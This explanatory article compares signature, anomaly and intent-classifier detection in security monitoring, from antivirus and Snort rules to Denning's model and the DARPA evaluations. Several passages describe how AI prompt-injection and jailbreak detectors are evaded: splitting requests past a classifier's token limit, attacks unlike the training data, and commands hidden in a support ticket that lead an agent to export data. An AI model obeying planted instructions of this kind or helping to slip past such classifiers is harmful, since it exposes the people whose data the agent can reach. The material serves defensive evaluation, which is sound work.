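# Signature, behaviour and intent detection in security monitoring, and what can protect AI systems

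## What do signature, behaviour and intent detectors look for?

Intrusion detection means monitoring events on a computer system or network for signs of an attack or a breach of the rules. For decades it has relied mainly on two methods. Signature detection compares each event with stored descriptions of known attacks. Behaviour-based detection looks at what a program, user or account does, and flags behaviour that is unusual or that fits a rule about harmful activity. Companies that run AI chatbots and assistants now also use intent classifiers, which are models that score whether a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange serves a prohibited purpose.

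A signature can be as simple as an e-mail subject and an attachment name. The 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of an e-mail with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named "freepics.exe", which together mark a known piece of malware. If the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe", a signature for the old name no longer matches.

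Anomaly detection is the kind of behaviour-based detection that starts from a learned profile of what is normal. In another of NIST's examples, web traffic normally takes up 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours, and a day on which it takes up far more triggers an alert. *Towards a Taxonomy of Intrusion-Detection Systems* (Debar, Dacier and Wespi, 1999) explains that a system built on knowledge of attacks accepts whatever it has no description of, while one built on learned behaviour treats whatever it has not learned as an intrusion.

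An intent classifier takes text and returns a score. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a pair of small open models that screen prompts, scores "Hello, world!" at 0.001 and a crude attempt to override a model's instructions at 1.000.

### One theft, three detectors

Suppose a thief buys the password of a customer support worker at a retailer. The thief logs in late one evening and uses the ordinary export function to copy the whole customer database to a laptop.

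The signature detector compares login records, network traffic and files with its list. Nothing matches, because the password is correct and the export function is part of the retailer's own software. Debar and colleagues noted early on that someone who abuses valid privileges exploits no vulnerability, which leaves a knowledge-based system with little to look for. The detector would still catch a thief who used a known hacking tool.

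The anomaly detector does better here. If the support worker normally opens forty customer records a day during office hours, an export of two million records at eleven at night is far outside the profile. But a patient thief could take fifty records a day and stay within the profile. And if the stolen account belongs to a database administrator who exports the full table every month, the theft may look like routine maintenance.

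A rule about conduct doesn't need a profile. According to the NIST guide, some products can flag the copying of a large database onto a user's laptop as suspicious. A rule against such copying would catch the thief under either account, but it would also flag an analyst with a good reason to take a copy.

The intent classifier has almost no evidence to assess, because an export leaves a line in a log but no request in words. The retailer could give that log to a language model and ask what the user intended, but any answer would rest on the time, the volume and the account's history, the same evidence the anomaly detector uses.

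Now the thief turns to an AI assistant and asks for a script that copies a customer table, in batches, to an outside storage account. A list of known attack prompts contains nothing like this. The AI company's behaviour-based detector has one coding request from an account that may be a day old, with no history to depart from. (If the thief uses the retailer's own assistant through the stolen account, a support worker's first ever coding request might stand out.)

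The intent classifier now has text to read, but engineers make the same request whenever they back up or move data. If the thief mentions that the account is someone else's, or asks to keep the copying out of the logs, a good classifier should flag the request. If the thief does neither, the classifier can either pass the request or flag the engineers' requests too. The request is malicious because the account is stolen, and the evidence for that is in the retailer's login records.

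Detectors perform worse without context. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) tested classifiers on untrusted text sent to AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks with software tools. It measured F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. A classifier scored 41% with only the incoming text, 50% with raw background about the agent and its organisation, and 72% with a distilled profile of the agent's intended purpose. The form of the context therefore mattered, as well as its presence. The experiment only tested text sent to agents, and a thief's purpose may be harder to identify than an agent's.

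### Two meanings of "behaviour-based"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the term "behaviour-based". Debar and colleagues use it only for detecting departures from a learned normal. Other people also use it for rules about harmful conduct, such as an alarm when logins fail more than four times in a minute. That rule doesn't require learning anyone's habits, and Debar and colleagues class this same example as knowledge-based, alongside signatures, because it encodes what an attack looks like.

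*Implications of IDS Classification on Attack Detection* (2003) reported that researchers had not fully agreed on the detection categories. The NIST guide avoids "misuse detection", a common synonym for signature detection, arguing that the term wrongly implies that only signatures detect misuse. In the broad sense, behaviour-based detection covers learned baselines and rules of conduct, while anomaly detection covers only the baselines.

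The two kinds produce false alarms for different reasons. An anomaly detector raises them over harmless activity that was absent from its training data, such as a maintenance job that runs once a month. A rule raises them over harmless activity that fits the same pattern as harmful activity.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests ways to find AI agents that employees run on work computers without approval. An agent typically holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands, but so do software installers and administrators' scripts. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", which is the same program connecting to a service unrelated to AI. Two behavioural rules flagged every twin in their tests. Their own detector flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs, because it also checked the identity of the software and the remote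 service against a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 addresses. Such a catalogue resembles a signature list. The tests were small, covering 24 workloads on a single workstation.

### What intent classifiers share with the older methods

Intent classifiers are attractive mainly because they can flag wording that nobody has stored, but they still learn from examples. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes several well-known prompt detectors that were built the same way, by training a small language model on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks.

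The known attacks function somewhat like signatures. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) evaluated fifteen detectors of hostile text and found that they work on inputs similar in form to their training inputs. One detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the attacks in a collection called BIPIA, whose e-mails, tables and code answers resemble PIGuard's training data. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents.

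Classifiers resemble signature lists only up to a point, though. PIGuard's training data included many of the attack strings that Liu used in a further test, but it caught those no more often than strings it hadn't been trained on (52.1% against 55.8%). A signature list would have matched the familiar strings exactly. A classifier retains something less exact than a stored attack, which helps it catch new wordings but makes it more likely to miss a familiar attack in an unfamiliar context.

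The harmless prompts work rather like a baseline, as does the profile of an agent's purpose in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*. The idea is older than language models. Debar and colleagues describe a technique called "user intention identification", which listed the tasks each user might perform and raised an alarm when an action fitted none of them. They classed it as behaviour-based.

Detectors can also learn cues as shallow as a keyword list. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) cites earlier work in which detectors flagged harmless prompts only because they contained words like "ignore" or "system". In the paper's own comparison, no type of detector performed best in every setting, and a simple word-based model stayed competitive on one of the harder tests.

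### Flags, misses and memory

Most intent classifiers and many anomaly detectors produce a score and flag anything that scores above a threshold set by the operator. The detection rate is the share of attacks that get flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless events that do. Lowering the threshold usually raises both.

Liu's AgentDojo test used 432 tool outputs with planted attacks and 585 without. Tool outputs are the text an agent gets back from a calendar, mailbox or bank record. The counts below are calculated from the rates Liu reports.

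| Detector and threshold | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | Harmless flagged | Harmless passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger model), set for 1% false positives | 300 | 132 | 6 | 579 |
| PIGuard, default threshold | about 320 | about 110 | 117 | 468 |
| PIGuard, set for 1% false positives | 9 | 423 | 6 | 579 |

A detection rate means very little without the false positive rate. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches slightly more attacks than Prompt Guard 2, but it also flags one in five harmless outputs. When the operator limits false positives to 1% of harmless outputs, PIGuard is nearly useless on this material.

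In the top row, 300 of the 306 flags are real attacks, a precision of 98%. But attacks make up over 40% of this test set, and precision falls steeply when attacks are rare.

Detectors can also be stateless, checking each request or conversation alone, or stateful, drawing on evidence kept from earlier ones. Simple signature matching is stateless and cannot catch an attack spread over several events when none of them is a clear sign by itself. The NIST guide describes signature matching in general this way, but Cisco Press describes "stateful signatures" that fire on a sequence of events, with a setting for how long the device keeps its records. Keeping records longer catches slower attacks but uses more of the device's resources.

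How much history a detector uses is therefore a separate choice from its detection method, and this applies to intent classifiers too. Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words), so developers must split longer prompts. If the thief asks for the script in several innocent-looking parts on different days, a classifier that scores each part alone never processes the whole request.

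### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and plain misuse

The thief's request for a copying script is plain misuse, which means asking an AI service for help with something harmful without using a trick. If the assistant refuses and the thief finds an input that gets the help anyway, that input is a jailbreak. In prompt injection, a third party supplies the instructions and the user is the victim. For example, the thief might hide commands in a support ticket, and the retailer's own AI agent would then read the ticket, follow the commands and export the data.

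People often treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, objected to this in a blog post (Willison (2024)). His test, as reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is that prompt injection requires an application to join trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from elsewhere. However, Pillar Security, a vendor, points out that two widely used catalogues of AI security risks, from OWASP and MITRE, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

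According to the *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, the classifier flags explicit attempts to override a model's earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. It therefore flags a harmless prank that tells the model to drop its instructions, and by design lets through the thief's polite request for a script. A buyer who sees the word "intent" on such a product might assume it detects much more than this.

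A detector that catches jailbreaks may not catch injections. On Meta's private test of direct jailbreaks, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. At the same false positive rate, Liu found that it caught 69.4% of AgentDojo's injections and 10.4% of BIPIA's. The tests differ in more than the type of attack, so the gap has several possible causes, but the 97.5% figure should not be assumed to hold for the two injection tests.

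### What replacement would mean

Evidence that an intent classifier catches attacks that signature and behaviour-based detection miss is a reason to add one. To justify replacing the older methods, an operator needs evidence that the classifier also catches everything they catch, without a serious rise in false alarms, delay or expense.

Signature matching also takes little computation. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling AI systems inside companies, uses it for known patterns such as disk-wiping commands because it runs locally, quickly and with predictable results. The design also uses a language model to judge the intent of requests whose wording matches no known pattern.

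The answer is fairly easy on the retailer's network, because the database export involves no prompt for a classifier to judge. It is harder on the AI service, where the thief has to write a prompt.

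## How does signature detection work, and what defeats it?

Signature detection developed alongside computer viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs. In the first well-documented outbreak, in October 1987, a virus known as Brain infected several dozen diskettes at the University of Delaware. Antivirus programs soon followed. The one Microsoft shipped with MS-DOS in 1993 recognised 1,234 viruses. It couldn't update itself, so users had to download new signatures from an electronic bulletin board and install them by hand.

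These scanners stored short fragments of viruses as signatures. *Fighting Computer Viruses* (Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, 1997) puts the typical signature at 16 to 30 bytes, compared with several thousand for a complete virus. A short fragment is quicker to check than a whole program, and several related viruses may contain the same one. The best scanners of the time could check 10,000 programs for 10,000 signatures in under ten minutes.

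Network monitors applied the same idea to traffic. Roesch (1999) presented Snort, a free program that checks each packet (a small unit of data sent over a network) against a list of rules. At the time, commercial monitors cost at least thousands of dollars, and their vendors could be slow to release new signatures. Anyone could write a Snort rule in minutes once they knew what to look for. When a set of attacks on Microsoft's web server became public, rules to detect them were available within a few hours.

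Two later formats extended this kind of sharing beyond network traffic. YARA, which Victor Alvarez of the file-scanning service VirusTotal wrote in the late 2000s, describes files. A YARA rule lists fragments of text or code and states a condition, for example that a file must contain any two of three listed fragments. Sigma, which Florian Roth and Thomas Patzke released around 2017, describes entries in system logs, and software translates each rule into the query language of whatever log system a company uses. Many Sigma rules describe suspicious conduct rather than one known attack, so they are behaviour-based in the broad sense, although people write, share and match them like signatures.

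### From a captured attack to a rule

To write a signature, an analyst starts with a copy of the attack. Roesch's method was to run the attack on a test network, record all the traffic between the attacking and target machines, and look for something in the recording that occurs nowhere else. The analyst turns that into a rule, tests it for false alarms on clean files or ordinary traffic, and sends it to users.

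Choosing the pattern takes judgement, because one that also occurs in legitimate software will cause false alarms. Kephart and colleagues at IBM automated this step. They measured how often short byte sequences appear in a large collection of legitimate programs, and their software then picked the part of each new virus least likely to appear in a legitimate program. Their tests suggested that these signatures caused fewer false alarms than those chosen by human experts.

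In Snort's rule language, a signature for the "freepics.exe" attachment in NIST's example could look like this:

```
alert tcp any any -> 10.1.1.0/24 25 (content:"freepics.exe"; nocase; msg:"Known malware attachment";)
```

| Part of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `alert` | Raise an alarm and record the packet |
| `tcp` | Check only traffic that uses TCP, the protocol that carries e-mail and much of the web |
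| `any any` | The packet may come from any address and any port |
| `-> 10.1.1.0/24` | It must be going to one of the 256 addresses in the protected network |
| `25` | It must be going to port 25, which receives e-mail |
| `content:"freepics.exe"` | It must contain this text |
| `nocase` | Capital and small letters count as the same |
| `msg` | The label that the analyst will see |

Snort sends an alert only if every condition in a rule holds. It starts with checks that need little computation, such as the port number, and searches the text last because that needs the most.

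An analyst who gets this alarm can see exactly what caused it. But the rule only checks for certain text, so if the IT department e-mails the staff to warn them about freepics.exe, that e-mail will set off the alarm too.

### Matching thousands of patterns at once

A monitor may hold thousands of patterns, and searching every packet separately for each one would be too slow. Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published a solution in 1975, originally for searching bibliographies. Their method merges the patterns into a single tree, where patterns that start with the same characters share a branch. The program then reads the text once, following the tree as it goes.

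Herrmann's lecture *Intrusion Detection Systems (IDS)* illustrates the method with three patterns: "blog.php", ".pdf.pif" and ".pdf.exe". If the incoming text is "blog.pdf.exe", the program follows the branch for "blog.php" as far as "blog.p", then finds a "d" where the pattern has an "h". A simpler search would go back to the second letter of the text and start again.

The Aho-Corasick method avoids this with links that it computes before any traffic arrives. One link connects "blog.p" to the branch for ".pdf.exe", because the last two characters of the first are the first two of the second. The program follows this link, continues from the "d", and finds ".pdf.exe" without rereading a character. Adding patterns makes the tree bigger, which uses more memory, but doesn't require extra passes through the text.

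### How much does an attacker have to change?

Signatures differ greatly in how easily an attacker can escape them. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) ranks the traces that attacks leave behind by how hard they are for an attacker to change, using a scheme that security analyst David Bianco named the Pyramid of Pain.

File hashes are the easiest signatures for an attacker to change. A hash is a short value computed from the entire contents of a file, and two different files practically never share one, so changing a single byte gives the file a new hash. Internet addresses and domain names take a little more effort to replace. An attacker's tools and working methods are the hardest to change, because changing them can mean planning a new kind of attack.

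For the signatures that scanners use on files, the comparison looks roughly like this:

| Signature | What the attacker must change | Risk of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Any byte of the file, for example by recompiling the program | Practically none |
| Byte pattern | The particular bytes in the pattern, which the attacker may first have to locate | Low, if the pattern is rare in clean software |
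| Rule for a whole family | The code that members of the family share, which is often the code that makes them work | Higher, because legitimate software may share some of it |

Family rules work because malware writers reuse their own and each other's code. Kephart and colleagues found that one 20-byte signature could recognise dozens of distinct viruses, including variants nobody had analysed yet.

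Herrmann uses Shellshock, a serious flaw in a common command-line program, to show how an analyst broadens a narrow detection rule. The first version matches one captured request in full, so almost any change to the request defeats it. Later versions match only a short fragment that the attack needs, and the last one also allows for differences in spacing.

Broader signatures also take defenders more effort to produce. According to Paine and colleagues, AlienVault, an open community for sharing such data, held about 5.5 million file hashes in January 2023 but entries for only about 27,000 malware families and 631 attacker groups. Anyone with a malicious file can compute its hash in a moment, but describing how a group works takes a long investigation.

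### Delays, variants and mismatched readings

Nobody can write a signature for an attack until someone has noticed it, so the first victims are unprotected unless an older rule happens to match. In the 1990s distribution added a further delay. An update took several months to reach a substantial fraction of customers, according to the patent *Method and apparatus for detecting a presence of a computer virus*. By the early 2000s vendors were sending updates every few hours. IBM's prototype "immune system" could produce a signature and a removal procedure in under five minutes once it had an infected sample.

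Faster updates don't shorten the time before anyone notices the attack. They also help less when an attacker builds new malware for one company, since there may be no second victim for the signature to protect. A late signature can still help the first victim. Paine and colleagues point out that defenders can search old records for a newly discovered indicator and find break-ins they missed, as long as they kept the records and the attacker didn't tamper with them.

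Variants are a problem even after a signature exists. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, described a virus that inserts random, pointless statements between its necessary ones each time it copies itself. The copies all do the same damage but have different contents, so a hash of one copy is useless against the next. A byte pattern works only if it comes from a stretch that stays the same. (AI services that store known jailbreaks have a similar problem, since rewording a prompt is easy.)

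Defenders respond by looking for whatever the attacker can't easily vary. Kephart and colleagues searched for several fragments of only three to five bytes, each tied to an operation that viruses need in order to spread. Ordinary software might contain one such fragment but would rarely contain many.

More recently, the Android malware Flubot generated 25,000 possible domain names a month for contacting its operators, too many for a hand-written blocklist. But an algorithm produced the names, and defenders who recover such an algorithm can run it to list the names in advance. In 2021 a filtering service run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to look up domains associated with Flubot.

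A correct, up-to-date signature can still fail, because the monitor and the target may interpret the same data differently. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) studied this in network monitors in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*. A monitor works from a copy of the traffic and has to predict what the receiving computer will do with each packet. The prediction can be wrong because operating systems differ in how they handle faulty packets, or because an overloaded computer drops a packet that the monitor has already processed.

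An attacker can exploit these differences to make the monitor and the target reconstruct different messages. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial products, and all four were vulnerable to every attack they tried. They also noted that a passive monitor "fails open", meaning that if an attacker crashes it, traffic continues to flow unmonitored.

Those results describe the products of 1998, and designers have since fixed many of the faults. Snort, for example, could not at first reassemble a message split across several packets, but later versions can. The underlying problem is harder to fix. If a message is encrypted, a monitor without the key cannot read its contents to look for a match. If a malicious program is compressed and unpacks itself only when it runs, a scanner that reads the file on disk may never read the code that the computer runs.

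### Cohen's impossibility result

Cohen also proved that no program can separate viruses from all other programs without ever making a mistake. Suppose that someone has built a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus". An attacker can then write a program that runs D on the program itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

- If D answers "virus", the program infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
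- If D answers "not a virus", the program infects other files. It is therefore a virus, and D was wrong again.

D is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Cohen used a similar argument to show that no program can always tell whether two programs are variants of the same virus. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list matching malware against a given set of templates among the problems with no perfect solution, so family rules have a theoretical limit too.

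Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that this result only rules out a detector that gives the right answer for every possible program. It doesn't show that virus scanning is futile, though people sometimes cite it that way. A detector could still be right nearly all the time. It could also avoid all misses by flagging everything, or all false alarms by flagging nothing. Cohen wrote that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus, and that a suitable virus can get round any particular scheme.

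Cohen and Evans disagree about detection by behaviour. Cohen argued that it is also undecidable. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into a runnable program. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus. Whether it does so depends on its input, so judging its behaviour requires judging the input first. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a system that watches programs closely and disrupts malicious actions could not be perfect. He thinks the difficulty is defining malicious behaviour precisely enough without also blocking useful programs.

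These positions are compatible, because Cohen asked whether a detector can classify a program correctly, while Evans asks whether a system can stop a harmful action as it happens.

The theorem is also a poor argument for replacing signatures with something newer. Evans notes that similar proofs cover any interesting kind of program behaviour, malicious or not, and they apply to a machine-learning classifier as much as to a list of byte patterns. It is more useful for a buyer to know each detector's error rate on the programs it will scan in practice, which can't be derived from the theorem.

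### Why defenders still use signatures

Paine and colleagues, who include NCSC staff, argue that signatures are practical because they are cheap and a small manufacturer with no security team can use them without the training that machine-learning tools require. Signatures are also short pieces of text, so people can share them by e-mail or in automated feeds. Finding one indicator may take a lot of work, but it can then protect thousands of organisations.

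One example from Paine and colleagues is APT33, a group that the security industry believes is state-sponsored. Investigators compiled 21 indicators of its activity (file hashes, e-mail subject lines, internet addresses and domain names) and circulated them to public bodies and companies. Paine and colleagues call the indicators an effective tool against the group but give no detection rate, so this is the judgement of experienced practitioners, not a measurement.

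Such fragile signatures still catch attackers, largely because attackers repeat themselves. Kephart and colleagues collected reports from several hundred thousand office computers and found that the ten most common viruses caused two thirds of all incidents, while about 95% of known viruses never appeared. Malware changes faster now than in the 1990s, so those proportions may no longer hold. But attackers don't always bother to change a file, even when they easily could, and a defender who hasn't blocked the old version will miss attacks that would have been easy to detect.

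Hash signatures are precise, but broad rules are much less so. Herrmann lists 18 kinds of Snort alert from a single internet-connected machine within 24 hours, including one for a routine "ping", which checks whether a computer is reachable. Signatures also match attacks that fail, such as an attempt to exploit software that the target doesn't run. Such an alert is correct, but an analyst still has to spend time dismissing it.

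It is hard to find good public figures for how much detection still relies on signatures. Firewalls, antivirus products and log-analysis systems all use them, usually alongside other methods, so it is difficult to credit a catch to any one method. The NCSC's filtering service, which refuses to look up domains on a list of known malicious ones, gives a partial measure. In 2021 it handled 602 billion look-ups for British public bodies and blocked more than 160 million, or about one in 3,800. The blocked total counts look-ups rather than attacks, and one infected device can make the same look-up many times. It also leaves out malicious domains that were not yet on the list.

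## How does behaviour-based detection work, and why did it not displace signatures?

Behaviour-based detection is older than antivirus software. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) proposed it to a customer whose computers already kept audit trails, which recorded who ran each job, when it started and how much data it used. The report argued that these records could establish a "normal" range for each user, and that a program could then list every session outside that range for a security officer to examine.

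The report ranked internal threats by how hard they are to find. A masquerader uses someone else's account, like the thief with the support worker's password. This activity adds to the real user's, so it should show up as odd hours, extra sessions or unusual amounts of data. A legitimate user who abuses their own access is harder to catch, because there may be no extra use. The report conceded that no statistical method would find small abuses, such as extracting two more records than the job required or printing Snoopy calendars. The clandestine user is the hardest to find, because they control the machine itself and can stop it from recording anything.

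The report's method compared two days of a user's logons by squaring the difference between the counts for each hour and adding up the squares. Five sample users scored 0, 8, 11, 41 and 107, and according to the report, a sensible cutoff should pick out the top two. The method only works for people with regular habits, because no hour is unusual for someone who logs on at every hour of the day and night.

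Dorothy Denning turned these ideas into a general model in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her premise was that anyone who exploits a weakness in a system has to use the system abnormally. According to Heberlein (2007), in *Statistical Problems with Statistical-based Intrusion Detection*, that premise set off twenty years of research. The parts of her model fit the retailer's network like this:

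| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whoever or whatever acts | The support worker's account |
| Object | What the subject acts on | The customer database |
| Audit record | An entry for one action, with the time, any error and the resources used | The account opened a customer record at 10:42 |
| Profile | A statistical summary of what the subject normally does with the object | About 40 records a day |
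| Anomaly record | A note that activity departed from the profile | Two million records in one evening |
| Activity rule | What the system does when a record arrives | Update the profile, or alert the security officer |

Denning offered five statistical models for the profiles. The simplest compares a count, such as failed logins, with a fixed limit. Another uses the mean and standard deviation of past activity. A multivariate model combines several measures, because a long session and a large download may each be ordinary but unusual together. A Markov model estimates how likely one kind of event is to follow another, and a time-series model also uses the time between events.

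She thought a good choice of model and profile would keep false alarms under control. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) found that later researchers often published false alarm rates with little or no discussion of how to reduce them.

### The mean-and-deviation test

Suppose the support worker opened 32, 34, 35, 40, 40, 40, 40, 45, 46 and 48 customer records on the last ten working days. The mean is 40. The average squared difference from the mean is 25, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, which is 5.

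The operator then chooses a number *d* and flags any day whose record count is more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. With *d* = 4, the detector flags days with fewer than 20 records or more than 60. A day with 50 records is two standard deviations above the mean, so it is not flagged.

Denning used Chebyshev's inequality to put an upper limit on how often the test will flag an innocent day. Whatever pattern the counts follow, at most 1/*d*² of them can lie *d* or more standard deviations from the mean. If a share *p* of days lies that far out, those days alone contribute at least *p* × *d*² × (standard deviation)² to the average squared difference from the mean. That average equals (standard deviation)², so *p* can't exceed 1/*d*².

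The bound is a worst case. If the counts follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, far fewer innocent days fall outside. The table compares the two cases for a company that checks one measure a day for each of 1,000 employees.

| *d* | Chebyshev's upper limit | False alarms a day at that limit | Share outside if counts are normal | False alarms a day if normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 250 | 4.6% | 46 |
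| 2.58 | 15% | 150 | 1% | 10 |
| 3 | 11.1% | 111 | 0.27% | about 3 |
| 4 | 6.25% | about 63 | 0.006% | fewer than 1 |

The gap between the two columns of alarms is very large, and an operator can't tell in advance where a company will fall between them. Human work rarely follows a bell curve, since people cover for absent colleagues and close the accounts at the end of the month. James P. Anderson Co. used a threshold of 2.58 standard deviations and described it as the outermost 5% of sessions. The correct figure is 1% for a normal distribution and could be as high as 15% for an unknown one.

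Even Chebyshev's limit assumes the detector has the right mean and standard deviation. Ten days of records give only a rough estimate of either, and a promotion or a new project can make both out of date.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets the thief copy more records without raising one. With *d* = 10, the support worker's limit rises to 90 records a day, so the thief could copy about 50 on top of the worker's usual 40.

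### Profiling programs instead of people

Programs behave more consistently than people because their code doesn't change from one day to the next. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore profiled programs that run with full administrator rights. They recorded each program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open or read a file.

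A complete run of a large program may never repeat itself exactly, but Forrest and colleagues found that short stretches of it are remarkably consistent. Their method slides a small window along the recording and notes which calls follow which. They illustrate it with a normal run of eight calls:

`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

(The call `mmap` places a file in memory, and `getrlimit` asks how much of some resource the program may use.) If the window covers each call and the three after it, the normal set is:

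| Call | Next call | Second call after | Third call after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open` | `read`, `getrlimit` | `mmap` | `mmap`, `close` |
| `read` | `mmap` | `mmap` | `open` |
| `mmap` | `mmap`, `open`, `close` | `open`, `getrlimit` | `getrlimit`, `mmap` |
| `getrlimit` | `mmap` | `close` | |

Now suppose that a later run differs in one place, with `open` as the fourth call instead of `mmap`. The detector finds four pairs that are missing from the table:

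- `open` with another `open` three calls later
- `read` with `open` two calls later
- `open` with another `open` immediately after it
- `open` with `getrlimit` two calls later

A run of eight calls contains 18 such pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4 out of 18, or 22%.

Forrest and colleagues tried this on sendmail, a widely used mail program. They sent 112 artificial messages designed to cover as many normal situations as possible, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, all of this activity fitted into a table of about 1,500 entries, and hardly any new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. They then compared attacks and errors with the normal set. These are the mismatch rates for a window of 11 calls:

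| What happened | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|
| Attack that gave a local user administrator access | 5.2% |
| Attack that gave the attacker an administrator's command line (four runs) | 1.7% to 5.3% |
| Attack that let an outsider change certain files | 0.3% |
| Two failed break-in attempts | 0.6% and 2.7% |
| Accidental loop between two mail-forwarding addresses | 2.3% |

The detector had no description of any of these attacks, yet it registered abnormal behaviour in every one, a success for such a simple method. But the forwarding loop, an innocent mistake, scored higher than the attack on files and one run of the command-line attack, so a threshold low enough to catch every attack would also have flagged the loop. Forrest and colleagues did not set a threshold and had not yet studied a mail server in regular use, so the experiment gives no false positive rate for daily operation. For a follow-up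 paper, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji also collected normal behaviour from live use.

The method also has a limitation that matters for the retailer. Forrest and colleagues expected it to miss an intruder who uses another person's account, because the programs still behave normally. They suggested user profiles to cover that case, but these bring back the difficulties of profiling people.

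### The DARPA evaluations

Until the late 1990s, researchers mostly tested their own detectors on a handful of attacks mixed with little ordinary traffic. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to run a larger and fairer test. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes the first round, held in 1998.

The evaluators considered recording traffic on a working military network, but this would have exposed private information, and attacking the network could have damaged it. Removing every private detail from the recordings was also impractical. They therefore built a simulated Air Force base network, in which software simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, editing documents and browsing copies of popular websites. Six research groups received seven weeks of labelled data for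 training, then two weeks of unlabelled data in which to find the attacks. The data contained more than 300 attacks of 38 types.

At ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected between 63% and 93% of attacks that had also appeared in the training data, depending on the category. They did much worse on new attacks that disrupt a service or let an outsider into a machine, missing roughly half of them, according to Lippmann and colleagues. A later paper by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, put detection of new attacks in the same two categories below 25%, compared with about 80% for old attacks. Neither paper explains the difference, but new attacks were the main weakness by either figure.

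The second round, in 1999, focused on that weakness. Eight sites took part, and the organisers launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types, few of which appeared in the training data. They also supplied attack-free training data, which anomaly detectors need. False alarms stayed below ten a day, but detection of new and stealthy attacks was still poor, and every system missed ten of the attack types completely.

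Lippmann and colleagues attributed the missed attacks to systems that did not analyse the traffic that carried them, computers that kept no audit records, and signatures for old attacks that did not match new ones. Anomaly detectors showed promise, but the best overall result would have come from combining systems that watch individual computers with systems that watch the network. Lippmann (1999) set a goal for the next generation of detectors to cut false alarms by a factor of 100 to 1,000 while catching more attacks.

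John McHugh criticised the design of both rounds in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000). His main objection was that nobody had shown that the artificial traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that cause false alarms. Real networks carry a steady stream of malformed and inexplicable packets from faulty software, so a detector that raises few alarms on clean simulated traffic may raise them constantly on a live network. He also questioned whether the mix of attacks was realistic.

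Later work supported him. In 2003, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found that some attack packets in the 1999 data had header values that never occurred in the normal traffic, purely because of how the organisers had built the simulation. A detector could score well by recognising those values. Mahoney and Chan's own detector, LERAD, caught 64% of attacks in the DARPA data at ten false alarms a day. It caught 40% on traffic from their university, according to Gates and Taylor, although that data contained few known attacks.

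Because the traffic was simulated, the false alarm rate is a poor guide to how many false alarms a real company would get. The drop in detection from old attacks to new ones is more believable, since both kinds ran against the same background traffic.

### Sommer and Paxson's explanation

Gates and Taylor observed in 2006 that a great deal of research had produced very few widely used anomaly detectors. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why hardly anyone relied on machine learning to find intrusions in real networks, when it already worked well for product recommendations, reading printed text and filtering spam. They gave several reasons, some better supported by evidence than others.

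A spam filter trains on both spam and ordinary messages, but an anomaly detector has only ordinary activity to learn from. Its training data must therefore be complete and free of attacks. Gates and Taylor point out that a profile built on data containing an attack will include the attack as normal. The sendmail experiment suggests that this problem is manageable when normal activity is so limited that nearly all of it can be collected, but a company's whole network is a much harder case.

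Errors also have worse consequences in security. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a security analyst has to investigate every false alarm, and a missed intrusion may be very expensive. The DARPA organisers considered a system that raises hundreds of false alarms a day almost unusable. Yet Gates and Taylor found published false alarm rates of 4% and 14% for one detector, and another paper that described a rate of "only 4.6%". Stefan Axelsson had already shown that even much lower rates are a serious problem when attacks are rare.

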